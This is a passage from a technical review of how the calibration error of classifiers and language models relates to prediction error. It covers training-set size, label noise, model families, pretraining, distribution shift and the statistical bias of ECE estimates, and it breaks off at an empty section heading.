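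Khan and Misri trained a much simpler classifier on the same examples, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and short character sequences. Its prediction error fell from 47.4% with 143 examples to 14.1% with 2,818, but its ECE rose from 0.123 to 0.159. The final ECE is higher than the final prediction error, so the classifier must have given some of its correct answers too little confidence, possibly because of its penalty on large weights. Penalized logistic regression therefore doesn't always show the steady decline in calibration error that theory predicts for the unpenalized version.

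*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also varied the number of fine-tuning examples, from 100 to 2,000, and found considerable effects on language models' confidence scores. The paper describes this as a change in calibration but reports the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A model can improve on this metric without its confidence getting any closer to its accuracy.

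### More examples with wrong labels

Extra data can make calibration worse when some labels are wrong. Khan and Misri replaced about a fifth of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong answers and kept the test labels unchanged.

| Training examples | Wrong labels | Prediction error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 | none | 14.6% | 0.059 |
| 2,818 | none | 13.1% | 0.072 |
| 1,413 | about 20% | 20.3% | 0.074 |
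| 2,818 | about 20% | 16.5% | 0.131 |

With the wrong labels included, doubling the number of examples lowered prediction error by almost four points but raised ECE by more than five. In the run with more examples, average confidence was 12.3 points below accuracy. Each row is a single run, but the difference in ECE is much larger than the spread across repeated runs on clean data.

A result by Zhao and colleagues explains why this can happen. Suppose a share $p$ of the training labels is wrong and all the test labels are right. On a simple task with two possible inputs, they showed that a linear classifier trained on unlimited data has a confidence of $1-p$ and an accuracy of 1, so its prediction error is zero and its ECE is $p$. If a fifth of the training labels are wrong, for example, its confidence is 0.8, the share of training labels that agree with its answer, even though it is always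 right on the test set.

Their CIFAR-100 experiments showed a similar but smaller effect. When they randomly reassigned 30% of the labels in half of the classes, the network was underconfident on those classes, with an accuracy of 68.9% and an average confidence of 62.7%. It was slightly overconfident on the unchanged classes, with an accuracy of 76.8% and an average confidence of 78.1%.

Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on a held-out part of the same corrupted data, so the wrong labels could also have lowered confidence at that step. No run separated this effect from the effect of the wrong labels during training.

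### A physics model that predicts its own error

A model that predicts a number instead of a class can give a standard deviation with each prediction. It is well calibrated if its errors are as large as the standard deviations imply.

Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics. For a given configuration of colliding and outgoing particles, the network predicts the squared amplitude, which determines how likely that outcome is. Their main example was a collision of a quark and an antiquark that produces two top quarks and a Higgs boson. They checked calibration with the pull,

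$$t = \frac{\text{predicted value} - \text{true value}}{\text{predicted standard deviation}}.$$

If the standard deviations are right and the errors are normally distributed, the pulls follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pulls that are too large in magnitude indicate overconfidence, and those that are too small indicate underconfidence.

As the training set grew from 10 to a million examples, the average squared error followed a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of the number of examples. For the largest networks, the power was about −1.9, so ten times as much data made the typical (root-mean-square) error about nine times smaller. The predicted standard deviations had to shrink just as fast to stay calibrated.

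Bahl and colleagues found that as the training set grew, most of the predicted standard deviations became smaller and the pulls moved closer to the ideal distribution. The networks still slightly overestimated their uncertainty in the tails. They compared whole distributions of pulls without reducing them to one number, so their results support the view that accuracy and calibration improve together but don't give a correlation like those in the buckling study.

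The design may account for part of the improvement. The predicted standard deviation covers noise in the data and the limits of the network, but not the uncertainty that comes from having too few training examples. That uncertainty is largest for small training sets and shrinks as they grow. The physics calculations also contain very little noise, so the prediction error can fall close to zero, as with the simulated columns.

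### Scaling laws for the size of uncertainty

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a study that first appeared in 2025, looked for power laws in the uncertainty of classifiers. They used ensembles and related methods that produce several predictions for each case, and measured three quantities:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.
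- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is meant to capture randomness in the data.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty. It measures how much the predictions disagree, and is meant to capture what the model could still learn from more data.

All three quantities use only the predicted probabilities, not the correct answers, so the results can't show whether confidence matches accuracy.

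For example, suppose an ensemble has two members, and on every case of a two-class task one gives the predicted class a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.9, for an average of 0.8. Total uncertainty is 0.500 (using natural logarithms), of which 0.468 is aleatoric and 0.032 is epistemic. After training on more data, both members give the predicted class a probability of 0.95, so total uncertainty falls to 0.199 and epistemic uncertainty to zero. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated before and after. If accuracy rises only to 85%, the uncertainties are the same, but ECE rises from zero to 0.10.

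Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small-image version of ImageNet. In most settings, the three kinds of uncertainty they measured followed power laws as the training data grew. The exponents varied unpredictably with the network and the training method, and with one combination of methods, epistemic uncertainty increased with more data. When they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2, all three uncertainties stayed flat as the number of examples grew. They suggest that the model's initial training used so much text that the fine-tuning data made little difference. Calibration could have improved, worsened or stayed the same while these uncertainties stayed flat.

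These power laws can help estimate how much data the members of an ensemble would need to agree to a chosen precision. But agreement does not guarantee good calibration, and Rosso and colleagues cite evidence that large ensembles can lose their epistemic uncertainty and become overconfident.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) tests whether epistemic uncertainty has the right size by comparing it with the model's actual errors. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the calibration error of this uncertainty fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, and then levelled off. The task was artificial and simple, so realistic problems may need a different number of examples.

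Comparing a model's entropy with its log loss can also test calibration. If a model's probabilities are calibrated for every class, its average log loss equals its average entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies a version of this test to text generation, comparing the entropy of a model's predictions as it writes with its log loss on text written by people. The difference shrank very slowly as models got larger. It hardly changed on ordinary text, though it did shrink on computer code.

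The study's theory assumes that model size and training data grow in proportion. If the calibration error then falls as the −0.10 power of the amount of data, reducing it to a tenth takes $10^{10}$ times as much data. In the theory of logistic regression, where ECE falls in proportion to $1/n$, the same reduction takes ten times as much data, though the two results use different measures of calibration. Three of the four model families in the study have undisclosed training details, so its experiments can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model.

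## Comparisons across model families, model sizes and pretraining data

The learning curves in the previous section follow one kind of classifier as its training set grows. Someone choosing between finished models, however, may be comparing ones that differ in architecture, size, training recipe and pretraining data all at once. Across such models, prediction error and calibration error can be positively or negatively correlated.

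### A separate curve for each family

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Their main comparison covered these families:

- ViT is an image transformer, pretrained on large sets of labelled images.
- MLP-Mixer also works on patches of the image, but uses only simple fully connected layers.
- BiT is a ResNet, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. It is also pretrained on labelled images.
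- ResNeXt-WSL is a related convolutional network that first learned to predict the hashtags on billions of social media images.
- SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained without any labels.
- CLIP learned to match images with text. It classifies ImageNet photographs from the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet.
- AlexNet is the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

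Every model except CLIP was trained or fine-tuned on the ImageNet training set. The researchers used 10,000 other ImageNet images to fit a temperature for each model and 40,000 to measure the two errors.

Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. The 2017 finding that modern networks are poorly calibrated therefore did not extend to these newer ones. But the three newer families overlapped in calibration, because some models were too confident or not confident enough on average.

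After temperature scaling removed most of that average bias, each family followed its own curve of ECE against prediction error. At the same prediction error, ViT had a lower ECE than BiT, and BiT had a lower ECE than SimCLR. Within most families, larger models had a lower prediction error but a slightly higher ECE. Between a ViT with 88 million parameters (adjustable weights) and one with 633 million, prediction error fell from 19.4% to 11.8% and ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, as its larger models improved on both measures.

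Increasing model size therefore can't make up for the choice of family. Enlarging a BiT model moved it along the BiT curve but never gave it ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration. The trend within a family is also sensitive to how calibration is measured, and among BiT models even its direction depends on the number of bins used to compute ECE.

### More images for pretraining

Pretraining could explain the gap between families, since some models were trained on far more images than others. Minderer and colleagues tested this by pretraining BiT models on three datasets and fine-tuning all of them on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling.

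| Pretraining set | Images | ECE, smaller BiT (26 million parameters) | ECE, larger BiT (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

More pretraining data consistently improved accuracy, especially for larger models. As the data increased, the smaller model's ECE stayed almost unchanged, while the larger model's ECE rose and then fell.

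These models also differed in how long they had been pretrained, so the researchers ran two more experiments. In one, they kept the number of weight updates fixed and pretrained on between 1 million and 13 million images. The number of images had no consistent effect on ECE. In the other, they fixed the set of images and varied the number of updates from about 110,000 to 1.1 million. Longer pretraining moved the models along their family's curve, lowering the larger model's prediction error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raising its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

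This is consistent with the learning curves in which more data improved calibration, because those experiments varied the number of labelled examples of the task itself. More of these examples reduce the generalization gap on that task, which limits how overconfident a network can become. Pretraining images give the network better features for telling the classes apart, but every BiT model was fine-tuned on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

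Temperature scaling also hides part of the effect of more training data on calibration, and the BiT experiments measure only the calibration error that remains after it. In the theory of logistic regression, extra examples mostly reduce a type of overconfidence that temperature scaling would remove anyway.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of public models, did find that larger training sets improved calibration. It compared models trained only on ImageNet with counterparts trained on ImageNet-21k. Its measure combines ECE with a second measure that averages calibration gaps over all 1,000 classes, so its figures are much smaller than ordinary ECE. The larger dataset reduced calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for 14 convolutional networks, and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for 16 transformers. Accuracy rose by two and three percentage points respectively.

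The two results may differ because Hesse and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the models' confidence. They also compared models that differed in more than their training data. For example, they paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with the BiT version, which has a different training recipe. Minderer and colleagues controlled the conditions better, but only for one model family.

Calibration may depend on the subject of the pretraining images as well as their number, though the direction of the effect varies. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested models that connect images with text on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Models pretrained on medical images generally had a lower ECE than general-purpose CLIP models, but one of them, MedCLIP, was very poorly calibrated on X-rays.

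*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a different paper from the one by Hesse and colleagues with the same short title, found the opposite pattern for satellite and aerial images. On corrupted test images, models pretrained on Earth observation data had a higher average ECE than general image models in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity. When every model received the same ordinary colour images, this held in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the other was a tie.

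### Why both errors rise under distribution shift

Accuracy and calibration have a weak and sometimes negative relationship on clean ImageNet images, but Minderer and colleagues found a strong positive relationship under distribution shift. They tested the same models on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They also used new photographs, artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, and images selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

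Both errors generally rose as the corruption became more severe. A model's accuracy falls on corrupted images, but its confidence usually falls by less, because its training did not fit its confidence to its accuracy on such images. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.80 on clean images might drop to 40% and 0.50 on corrupted ones, which would make its ECE at least 0.10. Minderer and colleagues add that noise alone should produce some correlation between the two errors, because random disturbances to a model's predictions increase both.

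For several families, a power law described the relationship well:

$$\text{ECE} \approx b\,e^{\,k},$$

where $e$ is the prediction error and $b$ and $k$ are constants fitted to each family. The table gives their values on ImageNet-C, after temperature scaling on clean images, with the ECE that each fit implies at two levels of error.

| Family | $b$ | $k$ | ECE at 20% error | ECE at 60% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
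| ViT | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.036 | 0.112 |
| BiT | 0.23 | 1.31 | 0.028 | 0.118 |

With $k$ close to 1, ECE is roughly proportional to prediction error. For ViT, it is about 9% of the error. The constants differ enough between model families that prediction error alone is a poor guide to ECE. At 60% error, the fits give BiT about twice the ECE of ViT.

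They also depend on the type of shift. When Minderer and colleagues fitted the ViT results on the other test sets, the implied ECE at 60% error was about 0.13 instead of 0.055, although that fit was much more uncertain.

Each point in these fits is one model on one test set, so much of the correlation arises because harder images increase both errors. It doesn't follow that the more accurate of two models will be better calibrated on the same images. Comparing model sizes at the same corruption severity provides more direct evidence. On badly corrupted images, the larger models in most families were both more accurate and better calibrated, whereas on clean images larger models tended to be worse calibrated.

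Underconfident models can behave differently. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.75 on clean images. Moderate corruption reduces these to 70% and 0.69, and severe corruption to 45% and 0.57. If the gap between accuracy and confidence has the same sign in every bin at each corruption level, ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and then rises to 0.12. ECE is low under moderate corruption because accuracy fell more than confidence did, not because the model became better at judging its own reliability.

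Minderer and colleagues found that the ECE of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks that tended to be underconfident on clean images, could improve as corruption increased. After temperature scaling on clean images, its ECE rose with corruption like that of the other families. Label smoothing was similarly misleading before temperature scaling, when the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

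In the medical tests of Sharifdeen and colleagues, accuracy and ECE both rose when the X-rays came from a new source. On chest X-rays from the same source as the training images, MedCLIP had an average accuracy of 65.8% and an ECE of 0.240. On X-rays from a different source, its average accuracy was 79.2% and its ECE was 0.290. The second ECE is larger than the prediction error of about 21%, so the model must have given some correct answers too little confidence.

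### Small networks with a low calibration error

Model size has a much larger effect when researchers train networks from scratch and leave their confidence uncorrected. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-100. They varied only layer width, used the full training set for 200 epochs, and ran each of 18 configurations with five random seeds. The table gives average results for six of the eight sizes of ScaleCNN, the simpler design.

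| Parameters | Prediction error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 58.3% | 0.013 |
| 80,000 | 43.3% | 0.037 |
| 307,000 | 33.5% | 0.073 |
| 1.2 million | 28.2% | 0.110 |
| 2.7 million | 26.2% | 0.102 |
| 4.7 million | 24.7% | 0.082 |

The smallest network was only 42% accurate but had the lowest ECE, while one that was 72% accurate had an ECE more than eight times as high. Across the eight sizes, the correlation between prediction error and ECE is −0.93. For the other design, MobileNetV2, ECE rose with each increase in size across ten sizes, from 0.016 to 0.072, and the correlation is −0.97.

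The smallest network was wrong more often than right, but its low ECE is probably better evidence of reliable confidence than Alnemari and colleagues suggest. They caution that the low ECE mainly reflects a match between the network's average confidence (0.425) and its overall accuracy (0.417), and not necessarily reliable confidence at every level. They computed ECE over 15 bins, though, so matching averages would not produce a low ECE if the gaps within the bins were large. The network's confidence also varied, averaging 0.57 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones.

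ECE probably rose because of memorization. A network with 22,000 parameters can't memorize 50,000 images, but a larger one can come closer. At 1.2 million parameters, average confidence was 0.83 and accuracy was 0.718. The difference is almost exactly the ECE, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence.

ECE fell again in the two largest ScaleCNN models. Alnemari and colleagues compare this to double descent, in which test error rises and then falls as networks grow. A simpler explanation may be that the largest networks already fit the training set closely, so further gains in accuracy leave less room for overconfidence. The correlation is +0.95 among the three largest ScaleCNN models, although three points are very few.

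Enlarging MobileNetV2 from 9 million to 20 million parameters improved accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points but raised ECE from 0.059 to 0.072.

### How the choice of models changes the correlation

A similar change of sign appears in a much larger collection of networks. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 117,702 trained convolutional networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection built for research on automated network design. One part of the collection varies how the layers connect, and the other varies their width. Each architecture was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small-image version of ImageNet, for the same number of epochs as the others in its part.

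Tao and colleagues compared accuracy with ECE on CIFAR-10 for the networks that differed in their connections. The more accurate networks were better calibrated among those with accuracy above 90%, but there was no clear pattern across all the networks. One reason may be that an overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its prediction error, which is below 0.10 for the accurate networks. This limit is looser for the less accurate networks, some of which may also be too small or simple to become overconfident.

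The effect of size also depended on the task. As the networks became wider, ECE on CIFAR-10 first rose and then fell, while on the small-image version of ImageNet it rose from about 0.03 to 0.08. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier reports that larger models are worse calibrated may reflect survivorship bias, because researchers tend to ignore architectures that perform poorly.

Surveys of public models cover only models that have already passed through such a filter. Hesse and colleagues tested 326 public models on ImageNet and found a rank correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and calibration error. More accurate models tended to be slightly better calibrated, but the relationship is too weak to be of much use. If the two measures are jointly normal, the more accurate of two randomly chosen models has the lower calibration error only about 54% of the time.

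The *p*-value of 0.03 probably overstates the evidence, because many of the 326 models are closely related and so aren't independent. When Hesse and colleagues separated the models by architecture, higher accuracy was associated with worse calibration among convolutional networks and better calibration among transformers, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite result for a different selection of ImageNet models, in which those with lower prediction error had higher ECE. It compares newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with older ones (Swin, ViT and ResNet). The pattern held with 25 and 50 bins and for two other measures of calibration error. Underconfidence among the newer models could explain the pattern, because an underconfident model's maximum possible ECE rises with its accuracy.

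For the medical models, the sign of the correlation between accuracy and ECE depended on the calibration method. Sharifdeen and colleagues fine-tuned eight image-and-text models with several methods meant to improve calibration, and calculated this correlation across datasets for each combination of model and method. With temperature scaling and two methods that modify the training loss, higher accuracy often went with lower ECE. With another method, which penalizes certain changes to the logits, higher accuracy consistently went with higher ECE.

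These correlations are based on very few points, with four retinal datasets, three tissue-slide datasets and two chest X-ray datasets. The correlation between two points that differ on both measures is always 1 or −1, so the X-ray results are weak evidence of how strong the relationship is. The variation across methods is better evidence, because it shows that a correction can change calibration and accuracy in different proportions on different datasets.

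Results for robot control are also mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examined models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements, in 22 combinations of model and task set. ECE tended to be lower on tasks with a lower failure rate for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but the trend was less clear for UniVLA and NORA. The Brier score and log loss improved fairly steadily as success rates rose for all the models, as expected, because both scores also include refinement error.

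### Architecture and training recipe

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major influence on calibration, because neither model size nor the amount of pretraining explained the differences between families. They speculated that convolution might partly explain these differences, since the two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, do not rely on it.

Later comparisons give little support to that specific idea. Hesse and colleagues matched 46 transformers with 46 convolutional networks of similar size and training type, leaving out convolutional designs from before 2020. Both groups had an average accuracy of 81%, and their calibration errors, 0.0046 and 0.0048, did not differ significantly. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, the newer, more poorly calibrated group includes both convolutional networks (ConvNeXt) and transformers (EVA and BEiT), so the difference in calibration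 there isn't between convolutional networks and transformers either.

Architecture can still affect calibration in other ways. Alnemari and colleagues used the same procedure to train a ScaleCNN with 680,000 parameters and a MobileNetV2 with 9 million. Both reached 70.0% accuracy, but their ECEs were 0.098 and 0.059, respectively. Such differences may not carry over to other tasks. Tao and colleagues found that an architecture's calibration ranking on CIFAR-10 was almost unrelated to its ranking on CIFAR-100, even though both datasets contain similar small photographs.

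The training recipe matters even when the architecture stays nearly the same. BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL are all built on ResNet designs, but after temperature scaling the versions pretrained without labels or with noisy hashtags had a higher ECE at a given accuracy than ResNets trained on ordinary labels. Hesse and colleagues compared further recipes by matching each group of models with standard versions:

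| Change from the standard version | Models per group | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 82% → 74% | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training only the last layer | 13 | 81% → 75% | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning the whole network | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Vision-language model, without training on ImageNet | 24 | 81% → 74% | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

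The calibration difference is only weakly supported for adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, and the difference for fine-tuning the whole network could easily be due to chance. The other two rows show how the mix of training recipes in a survey can determine the sign of the correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Training only the last layer lowered accuracy by about six or seven points and calibration error by more than a third. The vision-language models were less accurate than their standard counterparts by a similar amount, but had almost eight times the calibration error. A survey with many vision-language models would therefore tend to find that accurate models are better calibrated, while one with many models trained only in the last layer could find the reverse.

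The choice of models can also reverse the apparent effect of a training method. When Hesse and colleagues looked only at three ResNets, adversarial training reduced ECE from 0.272 to 0.088, in line with earlier research. Across the more varied group of 11 models, adversarial training slightly increased their combined measure of calibration error.

Hesse and colleagues found similarly conflicting results on training time. Across 19 convolutional networks, recipes with 300 and 600 epochs gave lower calibration errors (0.0026 and 0.0030) than the standard versions (0.0044). For five ResNets, the same two recipes gave a higher ECE (0.103 and 0.085) than the standard versions (0.040). They attribute such conflicts to the small selections of models in earlier work. But the change of measure may also be partly responsible, because the wider comparisons used their combined measure and the narrower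 ones used ECE alone. The long recipes also changed the loss, data augmentation and optimizer. The BiT experiment varied only the number of pretraining updates, so it is better evidence on training time, at least for that family.

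## How the measurement of calibration error depends on accuracy

Most of the correlations in the previous section use ECE, which researchers estimate from a limited number of test cases. Accuracy affects this estimate in two ways that can make comparisons between models misleading. Chance variation in the test set inflates the estimate, usually more for less accurate models. ECE also changes with the proportion of right and wrong answers, even if a model's confidence in each kind of answer stays the same.

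### Why a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.7. On average 70 of them are right, but in one test set the number may be 66 and in another 75. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it counts a chance deviation in either direction as calibration error.

If the true accuracy in a bin of $m$ cases is $p$, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

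$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc} - p| \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With 100 cases per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is 95% accurate has an expected gap of about 0.017 between its confidence and its measured accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model that is 70% accurate, the expected gap is about 0.037, so its calibration error appears to be about twice as large.

If $n$ test cases fill $M$ bins evenly, each bin holds $n/M$ of them. The inflation is then proportional to $\sqrt{M/n}$, so halving it requires four times as many test cases or a quarter as many bins.

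This inflation alone can make the two errors fall together along a learning curve. The table gives the expected ECE of a model that stays perfectly calibrated as it improves, with ten evenly filled bins that all have the same accuracy.

| Prediction error | ECE with 1,000 test cases | ECE with 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.008 |
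| 5% | 0.017 | 0.005 |

The correlation between prediction error and expected ECE is 0.98 in both columns, although calibration never changes. ECE is usually inflated less in practice, because a real model's accuracy varies between bins and its predictions in some bins are almost always right.

Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya and tested it on 1,065 examples. By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated model tested on that many examples, with ten evenly filled bins, would have an ECE of up to 0.034 at Laya's highest prediction error and up to 0.026 at its error on the full training set. The inflation should therefore have shrunk slightly as the training set grew, so it can't explain why Laya's ECE didn't fall.

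### The size of the bias

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) used simulations based on ten trained image classifiers to measure the bias. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence level. These curves have a known calibration error, so the researchers could generate test sets from them and compare the estimated errors with the true one. They used the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, so their figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary ECE, which uses the average absolute gap.

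The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true calibration error grew. When the true gap in a bin is zero, every chance deviation adds to the estimate, but when the gap is much larger than the chance variation, deviations in the two directions mostly cancel on average.

Even with 5,000 test cases, the usual estimate of calibration error could be off by two percentage points for a perfectly calibrated model. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true calibration error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed.

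Roelofs and colleagues also asked how many cases it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a perfectly calibrated one, allowing a false alarm in 5% of tests. Detecting a calibration error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above ten points.

Using fewer bins reduces the inflation but introduces the opposite bias, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin. With $M$ bins and $n$ test cases, the error hidden by the bins is, in the worst case, roughly proportional to their width, $1/M$, while the inflation is proportional to $\sqrt{M/n}$. Their sum is smallest when $M$ grows as the cube root of $n$, so the best number of bins only about doubles when there are ten times as many test cases. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* derives upper limits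 on the total bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases, and finds the number of bins that minimizes these limits.

### How the number of bins can reverse a correlation

This bias can determine whether prediction error and ECE are positively or negatively correlated. In the BiT models that Minderer and colleagues studied, the relationship between the two errors was nearly linear after temperature scaling, but the sign of its slope depended on the number of bins. They attribute the change in sign to a bias that depends on accuracy and grows with the number of bins.

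A simplified example shows how the reversal can happen. Two overconfident models answer 10,000 questions. The first is 95% accurate with a true gap of 0.02 in every bin, and the second is 70% accurate with a true gap of 0.01.

| | 95% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Expected ECE with 10 bins | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Expected ECE with 100 bins | 0.024 | 0.037 |

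With 10 bins, the more accurate model has the higher ECE, which is the correct ranking, but with 100 bins the ranking reverses. Extra bins add more to the ECE of the less accurate model, so they raise the correlation between prediction error and ECE.

Minderer and colleagues derived the bias exactly for a version of ECE that squares the gap in each bin. Let $C$ be the confidence of an answer, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bias is

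$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}(C - A \mid \text{bin } i).$$

Within a bin, the variance of $A$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the bin's accuracy. The variance of $C - A$ is smaller than this if the right answers in the bin tend to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. Let $\delta$ be the average confidence of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. The variance of $C - A$ is then $\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta)$ plus the variance of $C$. (The paper's lemma has $1-\delta$, but its derivation gives $1-2\delta$.) With narrow bins $\delta$ is small, so the bias falls as accuracy rises above 50%.

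*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) states the reverse, that the positive bias of ECE increases with accuracy, and cites Minderer and colleagues for this. The derivation supports that statement only below 50% accuracy. Above 50%, higher accuracy reduces the bias if the true gaps are equal. A more accurate model can still have a larger bias if it is also better calibrated, because its true gaps are then smaller.

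The bias can't explain the earlier finding that larger ViT models had a slightly higher ECE, because it raises the ECE of the smaller, less accurate model more. The true increase may therefore be larger than the measured one. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 images and 100 bins, or 400 images per bin. At that bin size, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to 0.016 at the smaller ViT's prediction error and 0.013 at the larger one's. The measured values were 0.010 for the smaller model and 0.017 for the larger, so much of the smaller model's ECE may be noise.

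Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at prediction error and ECE together. The ranking of models by ECE alone changed with the number of bins, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed.

The choice of bins matters less in some tasks. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared calibration methods for models that assign a class to every pixel of an image, and their ranking was the same with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. One likely reason is that each image contributes thousands of predictions, one per pixel.

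The choice of bins can also affect the measured ECE even when there are many test cases. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and mostly gave a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin boundaries can move a large share of the answers from one bin to another.

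### Less biased estimates

A simple improvement is to put the same number of cases in every bin. Image classifiers give most of their answers a confidence close to 1, so bins of equal width leave few cases in the lower ranges, which makes chance variation there large. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less biased estimates, although the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence was more spread out.

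Another approach is to estimate the inflation and subtract it. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed accuracy, which the test data can estimate. The corrected squared gap is

$$(\text{conf} - \text{acc})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{m-1}.$$

If a bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.75 and 70 are right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0021. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0004, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.02 instead of 0.05. The corrected value can be negative in a single bin, so the estimator adds up the corrected values across bins before taking a square root.

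Roelofs and colleagues proposed a third method, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises or stays level from each bin to the next. This relies on the assumption that a model's more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as its less confident ones. On the realistic simulations, its average bias was about 30% smaller than the subtraction method's, but the subtraction method was better for perfectly calibrated models.

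How ECE is estimated affects which correction researchers choose. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose between temperature scaling and two other corrections for each of ten networks. They found the best correction for three networks with the standard estimate and for seven with their own. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses their estimate for all its measurements of language models.

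*V-ECE* (2026) uses separate data for two steps. To estimate the average absolute gap, it uses the first set of cases only to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level of confidence, and the second set to measure the gap in that direction. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the directions found in the first step are due to chance, and the gaps measured in the second step average out to zero. A wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, so this method tends to understate calibration error where ordinary ECE overstates it.

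*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the model or the data. If every case has a different confidence, the sample has only one case at each level, and accuracy could in principle jump between neighbouring levels.

A simple simulation can estimate how much of a measured ECE could be noise. It keeps the model's confidence for every test case and replaces each outcome with the flip of a coin weighted by that confidence. The confidences are perfectly calibrated for these simulated outcomes, so the average ECE over many repetitions is what noise alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. If two models' measured ECEs are both close to this level, they provide little evidence about which model is better calibrated.

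### The mix of right and wrong answers

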